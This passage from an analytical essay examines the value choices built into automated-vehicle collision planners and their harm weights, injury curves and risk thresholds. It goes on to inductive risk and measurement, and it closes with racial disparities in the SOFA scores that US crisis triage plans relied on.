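where m and v are their masses and speeds and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they approach each other, and the fraction determines A's share of the change. Suppose a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on at 10 m/s each. They approach each other at 20 m/s, so the velocity of the light car changes by 13.3 m/s and that of the heavy car by 6.7 m/s.

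An S-shaped curve converts delta-v into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which means that the person's worst injury is rated serious or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical rating, and includes death. The coefficients come from US crash reports, and c_area depends on whether the impact is to the front, side or rear. Pedestrians, cyclists and other people without protection have a higher curve than people in vehicles, so the same delta-v counts as more harmful to them. With these curves, the planner would very probably rate the pedestrians in the wall example as worse off than the occupants.

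The curves use no information about age or sex. The designers also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, which in practice means that any two injuries above the threshold count equally. They corrected one bias in the data. Crashes into the driver's side looked more harmful than crashes into the other side because the driver's seat is always occupied. Without the correction, the planner might have put front-seat passengers at greater risk.

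If a trajectory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a cyclist and the collision would cause a harm of 0.3, the cyclist's risk is the probability multiplied by the harm, or 0.00003. The same two vehicles could collide at several moments along a trajectory, so the planner uses the highest risk at any moment.

### Four principles in one cost function

The planner combines the risks to different people with the formula

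J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight that someone has to choose. The Bayes term J_B is the average risk, and the equality term J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin term J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for slow progress and an uncomfortable ride.

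The last term, J_R, reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking the law. If someone could have a collision only by leaving that area, the planner gives their risk less weight. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, in proportion to the danger that its mass creates, and some to a driver who runs into the car ahead. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from relying on automated cars to stop and stepping in front of them.

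The planner comes closest to ranking people here, because it gives some of them less protection based on their conduct, though it considers only their conduct in the present situation. Its designers acknowledge that it can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

The designers say the car will never try to increase the risk to a responsible person for no benefit. The formulas as printed don't guarantee this, because the Bayes term is an average and the responsibility term is a sum. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of one quarter in the average. If the planner then subtracts half of a rule-breaker's risk, that risk has a negative overall weight, so putting the person in more danger would improve the plan's score. Presumably the designers meant to average both terms.

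The maximum acceptable risk can stop the car from taking a risk even when the trade-off looks favourable. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner allows more risk the further the car falls below its target speed, and the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only J_risk.

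### Results from 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving each principle equal weight but leaving out responsibility. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks that arose under each. The risks to the car itself were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. The harm from simulated crashes differed less between these two planners, and the total harm to road users outside the car was similar.

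Geisslinger later replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk between people, without knowing which of those people they would be. The average weights of the 247 participants whose answers counted were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Most participants were young men, and Germans were overrepresented, so these weights don't represent public opinion. The next table shows the total harm in the same 2,000 scenarios, where one unit corresponds to one expected serious injury.

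| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner reduces harm to other road users by 60%, since a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit. The survey-weighted planner causes almost the same total harm as the selfish one, but less than half as much to pedestrians and cyclists. Hölzer warns that fewer crashes can conceal a shift of harm onto vulnerable road users, and a regulator who looked only at these two totals could easily miss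 it.

The case for combining the principles is weaker. The Bayes principle alone results in less total harm than the mixture and only slightly more harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Maximin, which is meant to protect whoever is worst off, results in more than three times as much harm to them as Bayes. This is likely because maximin ignores probability, so a car following it can avoid a terrible but almost impossible crash by risking a less severe one that is much more likely.

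These differences may not carry over to real roads. There were so few crashes that a handful of scenarios could have changed the totals. Researchers had also made many of the scenarios deliberately difficult, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths, so a vehicle behind the automated car would hit it if the automated car slowed down. A human driver would usually avoid that. These rear-end collisions may explain why tightening the limit on acceptable risk didn't always reduce harm. When Geisslinger tightened the limit to one in 100,000, the survey-weighted planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, but when he tightened it further, to one in a million, harm rose to 12.73.

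The fixed paths are also why neither test includes the responsibility principle. If the other vehicles never react, it is always up to the automated car to avoid a crash.

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said in a press release that the next step was to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. The prototype would have been too slow for this. Geisslinger measured about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on a laptop, so 100 trajectories would take more than a quarter of a second, but the planner is meant to choose a new one every tenth of a second. He expected to speed up the prototype by processing trajectories in parallel. Most of the added computing time went into calculating risks, including the risk of hitting fixed obstacles such as road boundaries, and the ethical cost function accounted for only about 0.1% of it.

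### Criticism of the principles

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo have published a criticism of the Munich planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly conflict.

Someone can accept the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice and still see no reason to drive by the maximin principle, which the planner's designers trace to him. Rawls asked which basic institutions people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, and he was concerned with the prospects of the worst-off group over a whole life. The planner applies the principle to the most harmful collision that could happen in the next two seconds, even if that collision almost certainly won't happen.

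The principles can conflict. In the first section's example, swerving into a wall gave the car's only occupant a one-half risk of death, and going straight gave each of two pedestrians a one-third risk. The car would swerve under the Bayes principle but go straight under the equality principle. Geisslinger points out that using equality alone can lead to an option that is worse for everyone. For example, risks of 0.4 and 0.4 would rank above risks of 0.1 and 0.2. In his simulations, the trajectories chosen under the different principles were usually close together, but in some scenarios they averaged more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

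His dissertation defends the approach by arguing that no single principle gives acceptable results in every case, so an algorithm has to combine several, with weights that determine what happens when they conflict. He presents the planner as an improvement on existing software, not as a complete ethical theory. He also reports that 80.6% of the survey's participants gave nine answers that could all be reproduced by some set of weights, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that many people balance these considerations roughly as the formula does.

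That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about conflict, since most people hold moral principles that sometimes conflict, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. The survey responses varied widely, and Geisslinger accepts that their average is a compromise many participants might reject. Equal weights are not entirely neutral either. The Bayes and equality terms use risks, which are usually tiny because collisions are unlikely, while the maximin term uses harm without multiplying it by a probability. Without the exponent γ to shrink it, the maximin term would far outweigh the others, so the choice of γ also determines how much the worst possible crash matters.

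### Risk as others see it

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what its own car can see. Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this misses part of the danger to others. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car can see the slower car clearly and calculates a low risk. The other driver hasn't seen the automated car coming and could make a sudden move, so the risk is higher from her perspective.

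Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. That seems wrong, because the planner's delta-v formula gives the lighter vehicle a larger change in velocity, and it uses separate harm curves for protected and unprotected people. They are right, though, that it doesn't estimate how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

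One planner assumes that other road users expect the car to follow its planned path, but with some uncertainty, and it can minimise one of three measures of risk. The egoistic setting uses the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting uses the risk from the others' perspectives, and the collective setting averages the two. In one example, the car has to turn left at a T-junction. It turns before an approaching vehicle arrives under the egoistic setting, but stops and lets the vehicle pass under the collective setting. In another example, the car has to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerates into a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict its movements well, and otherwise waits for a larger one.

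Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the settings in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the average risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the others were about the car. It had very little effect on the car's progress, and at the T-junctions the car travelled about 52 metres on average under either setting. The altruistic setting had the worst overall results because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

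Within the simulation, raising one party's risk by 8% to cut another's by 20% seems worthwhile, because the collective setting did as well as the egoistic one or better on the combined risk. The percentages alone wouldn't show this, since the first party's risk may have been far higher to begin with. They also don't translate directly into injuries or deaths, because the simulation measures the severity of a collision by kinetic energy. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles again didn't react to the car.

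The direction of the effect therefore matters more than the exact percentages. If a small sacrifice by the automated car makes everyone else noticeably safer, a manufacturer can't defend a selfish planner by saying that protecting its customers protects everyone.

### Cars already on the road

It is much harder to find out how commercial automated cars choose between collisions. According to *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), automated vehicles often rely on fixed rules or predefined optimisation, and struggle with everyday choices such as whether to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist safely. That description fits both a car that compares expected injuries and one that only tries to avoid hitting anything.

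Companies publish their general methods more often than their specific trade-offs. The Google patents mentioned earlier describe multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, much as the Munich planner does, but a patent doesn't prove that any car uses the method. The driver-assistance company Mobileye has published a different kind of model, which sets safe distances and aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. This model doesn't need an injury curve, but it doesn't cover cases where someone else's mistake leaves the car with only harmful options. Geisslinger notes that Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, reported publicly on their safety concepts, largely voluntarily. Even a sound safety concept may not show how much risk to a cyclist the software accepts to protect a passenger.

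Geisslinger suggests two ways for regulators to find out which principle a car follows. They could require companies to disclose the principles behind their software, or even the code. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and regulators might not learn much from a neural network's code anyway. Alternatively, regulators could test cars in simulated scenarios where the Bayes, equality and selfish principles lead to different trajectories. They could then tell from the car's behaviour which principle it follows most closely, without reading the code. To set a pass mark, regulators would first have to agree on which behaviour is acceptable.

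Tests like these could also catch simple mistakes. Readers can find the swapped numbers in Pickering and Burnham's example because they published the formula and all the inputs. If a company made the same mistake in private code, its cars might steer toward the wrong people until a test or a crash revealed the error.

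## Where value choices enter a physical measure

Readers can correct the swapped numbers in the steering example, but they can't check its weights in the same way, because the weights don't predict anything that a crash test could contradict. Critics of physical decision rules see a general problem here. Their argument runs:

1. A measurement yields a number, such as a speed or a breathing rate.
2. To choose between people, a rule also needs a goal, a scale for how bad each outcome is, a way of combining outcomes for different people, and a threshold for acting.
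3. Physics supplies none of these.
4. Whatever physics doesn't supply must come from a moral or political judgment.
5. So no rule for choosing between people is value-neutral.

Many decisions need only some of these value choices. START sorts patients one at a time, so it never adds up outcomes for different people. A car that takes the option with the lowest score doesn't need a threshold. When one option is better for everybody, such as braking a moment earlier to lower the impact speed for everyone in the scene, the car doesn't need a scale for comparing a pedestrian's injuries with an occupant's. Braking earlier still serves the goal of hurting people less, but nobody disputes that value, so it does little to weaken the case for physical rules. The argument that these rules contain value choices matters only if people dispute some of those values.

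### Three pedestrians or two occupants

The steering system in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* contains at least one value choice. On its five-level injury severity scale, hitting the wall at 17.32 m/s puts each occupant at 3.71, and hitting pedestrians at that speed puts each pedestrian at 3.37.

Suppose there are two occupants and three pedestrians. The simplest comparison adds up the levels, which gives 7.41 for the wall and 10.12 for the pedestrians, so the car hits the wall. The designers instead gave level n a weight of (n!)². With the arithmetic corrected, the wall scores 834 and the pedestrians 715, so the car hits the three pedestrians. Both calculations use the same speed, crush depth and number of people, and neither uses personal data.

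| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Two occupants | Three pedestrians | The car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7.41 | 10.12 | The wall |
| Squares: 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 27.9 | 34.9 | The wall |
| Factorials: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 | 37.4 | 38.2 | The wall |
| Squared factorials: 1, 4, 36, 576, 14,400 | 834 | 715 | The pedestrians |

Both crashes fall between levels 3 and 4, so the result depends only on how many times worse level 4 is than level 3. If this ratio is r, the car hits the pedestrians when

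3 × (0.6255 + 0.3745r) < 2 × (0.2946 + 0.7054r),

which is true if r is greater than about 4.5. The ratio is 1.3 on the linear scale, 4 with plain factorials and 16 with squared ones.

Many people would share the designers' aim of avoiding the most severe crashes, since one death seems worse than several broken legs. But that aim doesn't determine how much more a severe crash should count, and the published weights are hard to defend. A crash at level 5 counts as much as 14,400 crashes at level 1, so the car would hit 14,399 pedestrians at 24 km/h to avoid hitting one at 89 km/h. In the British crash sample the designers cite, a third of the pedestrians hit at 20 to 30 km/h suffered severe injuries. At that rate, the car would severely injure about 4,750 people to spare one person the faster crash. No car will face this choice, but it shows that the weights reflect neither injury data nor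 anyone's considered view of how bad injuries are.

The designers call their algorithm utilitarian, but utilitarianism only requires them to add up harms. It doesn't determine the weights, such as how many minor injuries are as bad as a death.

Perhaps the ratio should have come from injury statistics. Level 3 means hitting a pedestrian at about 56 km/h, and level 4 at about 72 km/h. In the British sample, 11% of pedestrians hit at 50 to 60 km/h died, compared with 50% of those hit at more than 60 km/h. If only deaths count, level 4 is therefore about 4.5 times as bad as level 3, which is almost exactly the ratio at which the car's choice changes. But every pedestrian in both groups suffered at least a severe injury. If severe injuries count as much as deaths, the two levels are equally bad, and the car hits the wall because fewer people are in the car than on the road.

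The sample is small, so these percentages are rough. A larger sample would make them more precise, but there would still be one ratio for deaths and another for deaths and severe injuries combined. Someone has to decide which outcomes to count before using statistics to set the scale.

### Death and lasting injury

The Munich planner bases its scale on injury data, so it avoids arbitrary weights like 14,400. But its designers declined to say whether death or a lifelong injury is worse. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* defines harm as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which counts both alike.

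Putting death and disabling injury in one category may look neutral, but it treats them as equally bad, which conflicts with the view that death is much worse. The designers may have wanted to avoid an offensive judgment about life with a disability, but treating a disabling injury as exactly as bad as death is not much kinder. The category also has a lower limit, so a moderate injury that keeps someone off work for a month isn't counted.

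The designers also claim that one can establish a proportional relationship between speed and the severity of harm "independently of any ethical evaluation". This is partly right. For one person in one kind of crash, a faster impact is worse whether one counts broken bones, days in hospital or deaths, so people with very different values can agree on that order.

The planner multiplies harm by the probability of a collision, so it needs a measure of how much worse a faster impact is. Suppose it must choose between two manoeuvres that endanger the same pedestrian, and that the percentages from the British sample apply.

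| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the pedestrian | 10% | 4% |
| Impact speed | 35 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Chance of severe injury or death | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Chance of death | 0.4% | 2.0% |

A planner that counts severe injury and death alike chooses manoeuvre B, which is five times as likely to kill the pedestrian, while a planner that counts only deaths chooses manoeuvre A. The actual Munich curves would give different figures, because the British definition of a severe injury differs from MAIS3+. But any curve for serious injuries levels off at speeds where nearly everyone hit is seriously hurt, while the curve for deaths can still be rising steeply. Both curves are factual, but facts about speed and injury don't determine which one a planner should use.

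The designers acknowledge that estimating harm raises ethical questions. They also want a consensus among all road users to set the weights of the planner's principles and the maximum acceptable risk. Their examples of what this consensus should decide don't include the definition of harm, although it can change the car's choice just as much.

### How much evidence is enough

Thresholds raise a problem that philosophers of science call *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid moral judgments even in the laboratory. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that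 a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

A triage tag involves the same kind of judgment. Let p be the probability that a casualty needs immediate care. If she does, a yellow tag causes harm M, because she waits too long. If she doesn't, a red tag causes harm F, because she takes up an ambulance that someone else needs. A red tag is the better choice when

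p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

If missing a patient is nine times as bad as an unnecessary red tag, the medic should use a red tag whenever p is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, p has to be above 50%. Medical records can show how p varies with breathing rate. They can also help estimate M and F, but only after someone has decided which harms to count. If only deaths matter, M and F are numbers of expected deaths, and better data could in principle determine the threshold. If suffering also matters, someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to deaths.

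START's limit of 30 breaths a minute therefore implies some view of how bad the two errors are, even if its developers never thought of it that way. The Munich planner's limit on risk more openly depends on a value judgment. A United Nations document requires that automated vehicles cause no "non-tolerable risk", and no instrument can measure what people should tolerate. The planner's designers suggest the risk from human drivers as a first indication of what is tolerable, but they think the public will demand considerably more safety.

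Engineers also have to decide how accurate a model must be. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* compares two uses of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other objects. Accuracy of 75% is merely inconvenient if the program switches on the lights in an office, but the program should be nearly perfect if it prevents a car from hitting pedestrians.

A small error in the steering system's spring model can determine whether the car hits a wall or three pedestrians. The model gave a crush depth about 4% greater than the detailed computer model did, which most engineers would consider a good result. If it overstates the depth by the same proportion at 17.32 m/s, the better estimate is 0.661 metres instead of 0.687. The score for the two occupants then falls from 834 to about 656, below the 715 for the three pedestrians, and the car should hit the wall instead of the pedestrians. An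 underestimate would put the occupants in more danger. Engineers who accept the model as accurate enough also accept the risk of these mistakes.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's account of what scientists do and argues that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Because people can use the same hypothesis for many purposes, there is no single threshold at which a scientist should accept it.

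Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This reply seems weak, because one can hold a degree of confidence without deciding to accept anything. But Jeffrey's argument applies only to software that stops at reporting a probability. A program that calculates a patient's chance of survival can leave the decision to a doctor, whereas an automated car has to choose where to steer. Johnson makes a similar point about machine learning in general, since most such programs classify cases or automate decisions.

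A probability alone can strongly influence a decision. Johnson cites evidence that computer-generated risk scores sway judges' rulings, even though judges are free to ignore them. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that because people defer to scientists, scientists must consider what will happen if their statements are wrong. Her paper *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers had tried to keep values out of hypothesis testing, partly in response to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. A hospital that buys triage software has a similar reason to ask what its doctors will do when it shows a 7% chance of survival.

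### Which choices are moral ones

Some parts of a physical measure that physics doesn't supply come from data rather than from a moral or political judgment. Pickering and Burnham, for example, chose the stiffness of their spring by fitting a line to crash data. A designer who cared more about pedestrians would have no reason to change that stiffness except to make it more accurate.

Johnson thinks even choices like this can involve values, because a preference for simple theories can reflect whom researchers treat as the normal case. American regulators approved the same dose of the sleeping pill Ambien for men and women in 1992, although women's bodies process it differently. It took about twenty years to discover that women were taking nearly twice as much as they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning.

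In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg finds some of Johnson's reasoning too quick. Designers often have good epistemic reasons for their choices, meaning reasons to expect that a method will find the truth. He still agrees that putting those reasons into practice always involves some value judgments. He also distinguishes the reason that motivates a choice from the reason that would justify it. A designer might measure harm by MAIS3+ injuries because a crash database makes them easy to count. That convenience explains her choice, but the pedestrian in manoeuvre B deserves a better justification.

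A more defensible version of the premise would be that a choice needs a moral justification, whatever the designer was thinking, if it can change who gets hurt and evidence alone can't show which option is right. The argument then succeeds for most rules that decide between people, even though many of the numbers in those rules are ordinary empirical estimates.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the term *constructs* for things that nobody can observe directly, such as risk, need or the quality of a teacher. Designers who want software to measure a construct have to infer it from something observable. Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count or whether to use a wheelchair user's sitting height, and measuring a construct requires many more.

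Some of these assumptions are plain mistakes. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a fixed one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits. We can see that this is wrong without settling a moral question. Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking whether a measure gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. Moving the window by a few days would have exposed the problem.

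Two engineers may disagree about whether crush depth predicts injury, and crash records can show who is right. Other disagreements are about what the construct means. If the engineers disagree about how much worse death is than a lasting disability, their dispute is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to have these disputes openly, because expressing them mathematically makes them harder to follow for the people the system affects.

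| Choice | Could evidence show that it is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Stiffness of the spring | Yes |
| Matching crush depth to a pedestrian's impact speed | Yes, once someone has said which injuries are equally bad |
| START's limit of 30 breaths a minute | Yes, once someone has said how bad each kind of error is |
| Squared factorials | No, since they predict nothing |
| Counting death and serious injury alike | No |

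All five choices can change who gets hurt. The two in the middle rows are the most likely to cause confusion because each combines an empirical question with a moral one, so someone who objects to the moral part may get a reply about the data.

### Impartial without being neutral

Defenders of physical rules can accept nearly all of this and still claim that the rules are impartial, though not that they are value-neutral. Weighing injuries involves values, but unlike weighing occupations, it doesn't require an opinion about whose life matters more. A city that sets its speed limit at 50 km/h instead of 30 makes a political judgment to accept some extra deaths in return for shorter journeys, but the limit applies to everyone, and nobody chose it to favour any particular person. The choice between plain and squared factorials is also a moral one, but the designer who makes it doesn't know who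 will be standing in the road.

This defence is limited because a carmaker knows that its customers will usually be inside the car, even if it doesn't know the names of the people in a future crash. In the example with three pedestrians, squared factorials protect the occupants. If a carmaker tried all four scales in the earlier table and kept the one that was best for its customers, its choice would not be impartial, even though the resulting rule would be person-blind. One test of impartiality is whether the designers would accept the weights without knowing whether they would be inside the car or in front of it. Geisslinger put his survey participants in roughly that position.

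People who disagree about morality also have to live under the same rule. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept the same result without agreeing on the theory behind it. A Kantian may support a rule against choosing victims by age on grounds of dignity, a utilitarian out of concern about unreliable sensors and abuse, and a Catholic bishop out of a belief that every life is sacred. If they had to agree on reasons first, they might never agree on the rule. Sunstein also thinks it shows respect to leave other people's deepest convictions unchallenged when a decision doesn't depend on them.

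People can agree more easily on which inputs to leave out than on how to weigh the rest. This seems to have happened in Germany's ethics commission, whose members agreed to ban distinctions by age and sex but remained divided over some cases of offsetting some lives against others.

Agreement on general words is less useful because, as Sunstein noted, people can share an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it means in particular cases. The German Act's statement that human life has the highest priority is probably an agreement of this kind, and people disagree again as soon as someone has to turn the phrase into a number.

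A better approach may be to seek agreement on particular cases and infer the weights from them. Suppose a panel of citizens considers the car with two occupants and three pedestrians, and nearly all of them think it should hit the wall. Some want to save the larger number, some think that people who choose to ride in a car should bear its risks, and some find the alternative outrageous. If the designers keep the rest of the system as it is, this one verdict rules out every scale on which level 4 is more than about 4.5 times as bad as level 3. A few dozen such verdicts might narrow the weights to a small range. If the verdicts conflict, no set of weights would fit them all, and the designers would have to explain which ones they had overridden.

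Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, addressed cases where disagreement remains. In 1997 they proposed a standard called *accountability for reasonableness* for health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. People may never agree on the right principles for rationing, but they can ask for a fair process with four features:

- The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
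- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs fairly with limited resources.
- Patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer revises its policies when new evidence or arguments appear.
- A regulator or some other body makes sure that all this happens.

The steering system does well on publication but worse on reasons. Almost anyone could accept avoiding the worst crashes as a reason, but it supports plain factorials as well as squared ones, and the designers don't explain why they chose squaring. Challenges are harder on the road than in health insurance because a pedestrian can't appeal in the second before an impact, so they would have to concern the rule itself. For example, a cyclists' association could ask a regulator to change a weight before the next software update.

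A fair process can still produce a bad rule, and a wealthy carmaker will usually have more influence on the process than a cyclists' association. But the process gives people who dislike a rule something specific to object to and a way to get it changed, which they don't have when the rule's makers present it as pure physics.

### When numbers end the debate

Officials often have a reason to present their rules that way. People commonly accept numbers as the way to achieve objectivity, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter found that calculation appeals most to officials whose judgment outsiders don't trust. In the nineteenth century, British actuaries had a secure enough reputation to tell Parliament that their work depended on judgment and could not be reduced to formulas. The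 US Army Corps of Engineers was less secure. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans for dams and waterways, it responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits.

Porter doesn't think officials would necessarily do better without the numbers. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, he warns that people with discretion may respond to the suffering of those close to them instead of distributing resources rationally. This especially harms people whom others see as different, as critics of the Seattle dialysis committee complained. A published score would have given a nonconformist like Thoreau a better chance of getting dialysis. Porter would still allow professionals some discretion to temper the rules.

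The technical appearance of a rule can protect patients and pedestrians from prejudice, but it can also protect the rule's designers from questions. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that decisions about measurement are often decisions about how to govern people, though nobody presents them that way. A company that defines employee quality as average salary over the past three years has adopted a promotion policy, and probably an unfair one, without having to defend it as a policy.

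If a car with the steering system killed three pedestrians, the manufacturer could truthfully say that the software chose the option with the lowest predicted severity. The families would not learn from this why the car hit the pedestrians, because the software always chooses the lowest score on whatever scale it has. The manufacturer could say the same if it had used plain factorials and the car had hit the wall. The manufacturer could say more usefully that it treated level 4 as 16 times as bad as level 3, and that the pedestrians would have been safe at any figure below about 4.5.

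Few people who read (n!)² in a formula will see that the lives of three pedestrians can depend on the exponent, so publishing the code wouldn't be enough to make this clear. A regulator could instead require manufacturers to run their planners on a standard set of crashes with several plausible scales, and to list every case in which changing the scale changes whom the car would hit. Readers would need no mathematics to understand the list, and they could argue about the cases directly.

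## Equal inputs and unequal results

A rule whose weights are public may still hurt one group more than another. An *unequal effect* is a systematic difference in how a rule treats groups even though the rule does not use group membership as an input. Lawyers call it disparate impact or indirect discrimination. It can arise because a measurement predicts less accurately for some people, because it reflects the damage earlier disadvantage did to their health, or because the same physical impact injures them more badly. Much of the evidence comes from American hospitals, which planned during the COVID-19 pandemic to ration intensive care by organ-failure scores.

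### From blood tests to priority tiers

The SOFA score adds up six ratings, each running from 0 for normal function to 4 for the worst failure.

| Organ system | What staff measure |
|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood, relative to the oxygen the patient breathes in |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and any drugs that support it |
| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood |
| Clotting | Platelet count |
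| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how the patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves |

*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors developed the score to monitor patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, not to decide who gets a bed. American states nevertheless built their "crisis standards of care", the plans for rationing in an emergency, largely around it. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three plans that many other states and hospitals imitated.

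| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | None | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only patients in the first tier would get intensive care. A patient with a score of 7 would therefore have a bed in New York or Maryland but not in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania and Maryland also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses.

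American hospitals generally did not put these plans into effect (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021, *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*). The research therefore shows only who would probably have lost a bed if hospitals had used them.

### Black and white patients with the same score

Miller and colleagues studied the records of 95,549 Black and white patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups, and Pennsylvania's plan would have placed 66.9% of Black patients and 68.0% of white patients in the first tier. Comparing only these shares would have revealed little wrong, but 2.7% of the Black patients in that tier died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the white patients. Within the same hospital, Black patients in the tier had 35% lower odds of dying than white patients, so the score had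 overstated Black patients' risk of death.

Miller and colleagues then calculated that equalizing the odds of death between Black and white patients who got a bed would require moving the thresholds by two points for Black patients. In a severe shortage, this would have raised 15.6% of Black patients' admissions into Pennsylvania's first tier and 6.5% into Maryland's.

The score probably had not misjudged all of these people. Equal average death rates across a tier don't show that two patients near the threshold have equal chances. The people Maryland's plan would move up have scores of 9 or 10. In their current tier, 26.2% of Black patients and 23.8% of white patients died, and the odds were about equal after adjustment for differences between hospitals. Moving only the Black patients up would probably not have saved more lives. The case for moving Black patients up is stronger in Pennsylvania,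 where those in the second tier had 22% lower odds of dying than white patients.

The Black patients in the study were also nearly eight years younger on average, which is one reason they might survive more often at a given score. Across the range of scores, Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same score. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and diagnosis reduced this to 1%, so these factors seem to explain only part of the gap.

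*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found the same kind of error in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, the error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the first tier. The abstract also reports that 81.6% of Black patients were in lower tiers, which seems inconsistent with the one-third in Miller's data. In Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, one of the researchers instead describes the 81.6% as the share of Black patients in the lower tiers who should have been in the first, which seems more plausible. The two studies are not fully independent, since Ashana and Miller worked on both.

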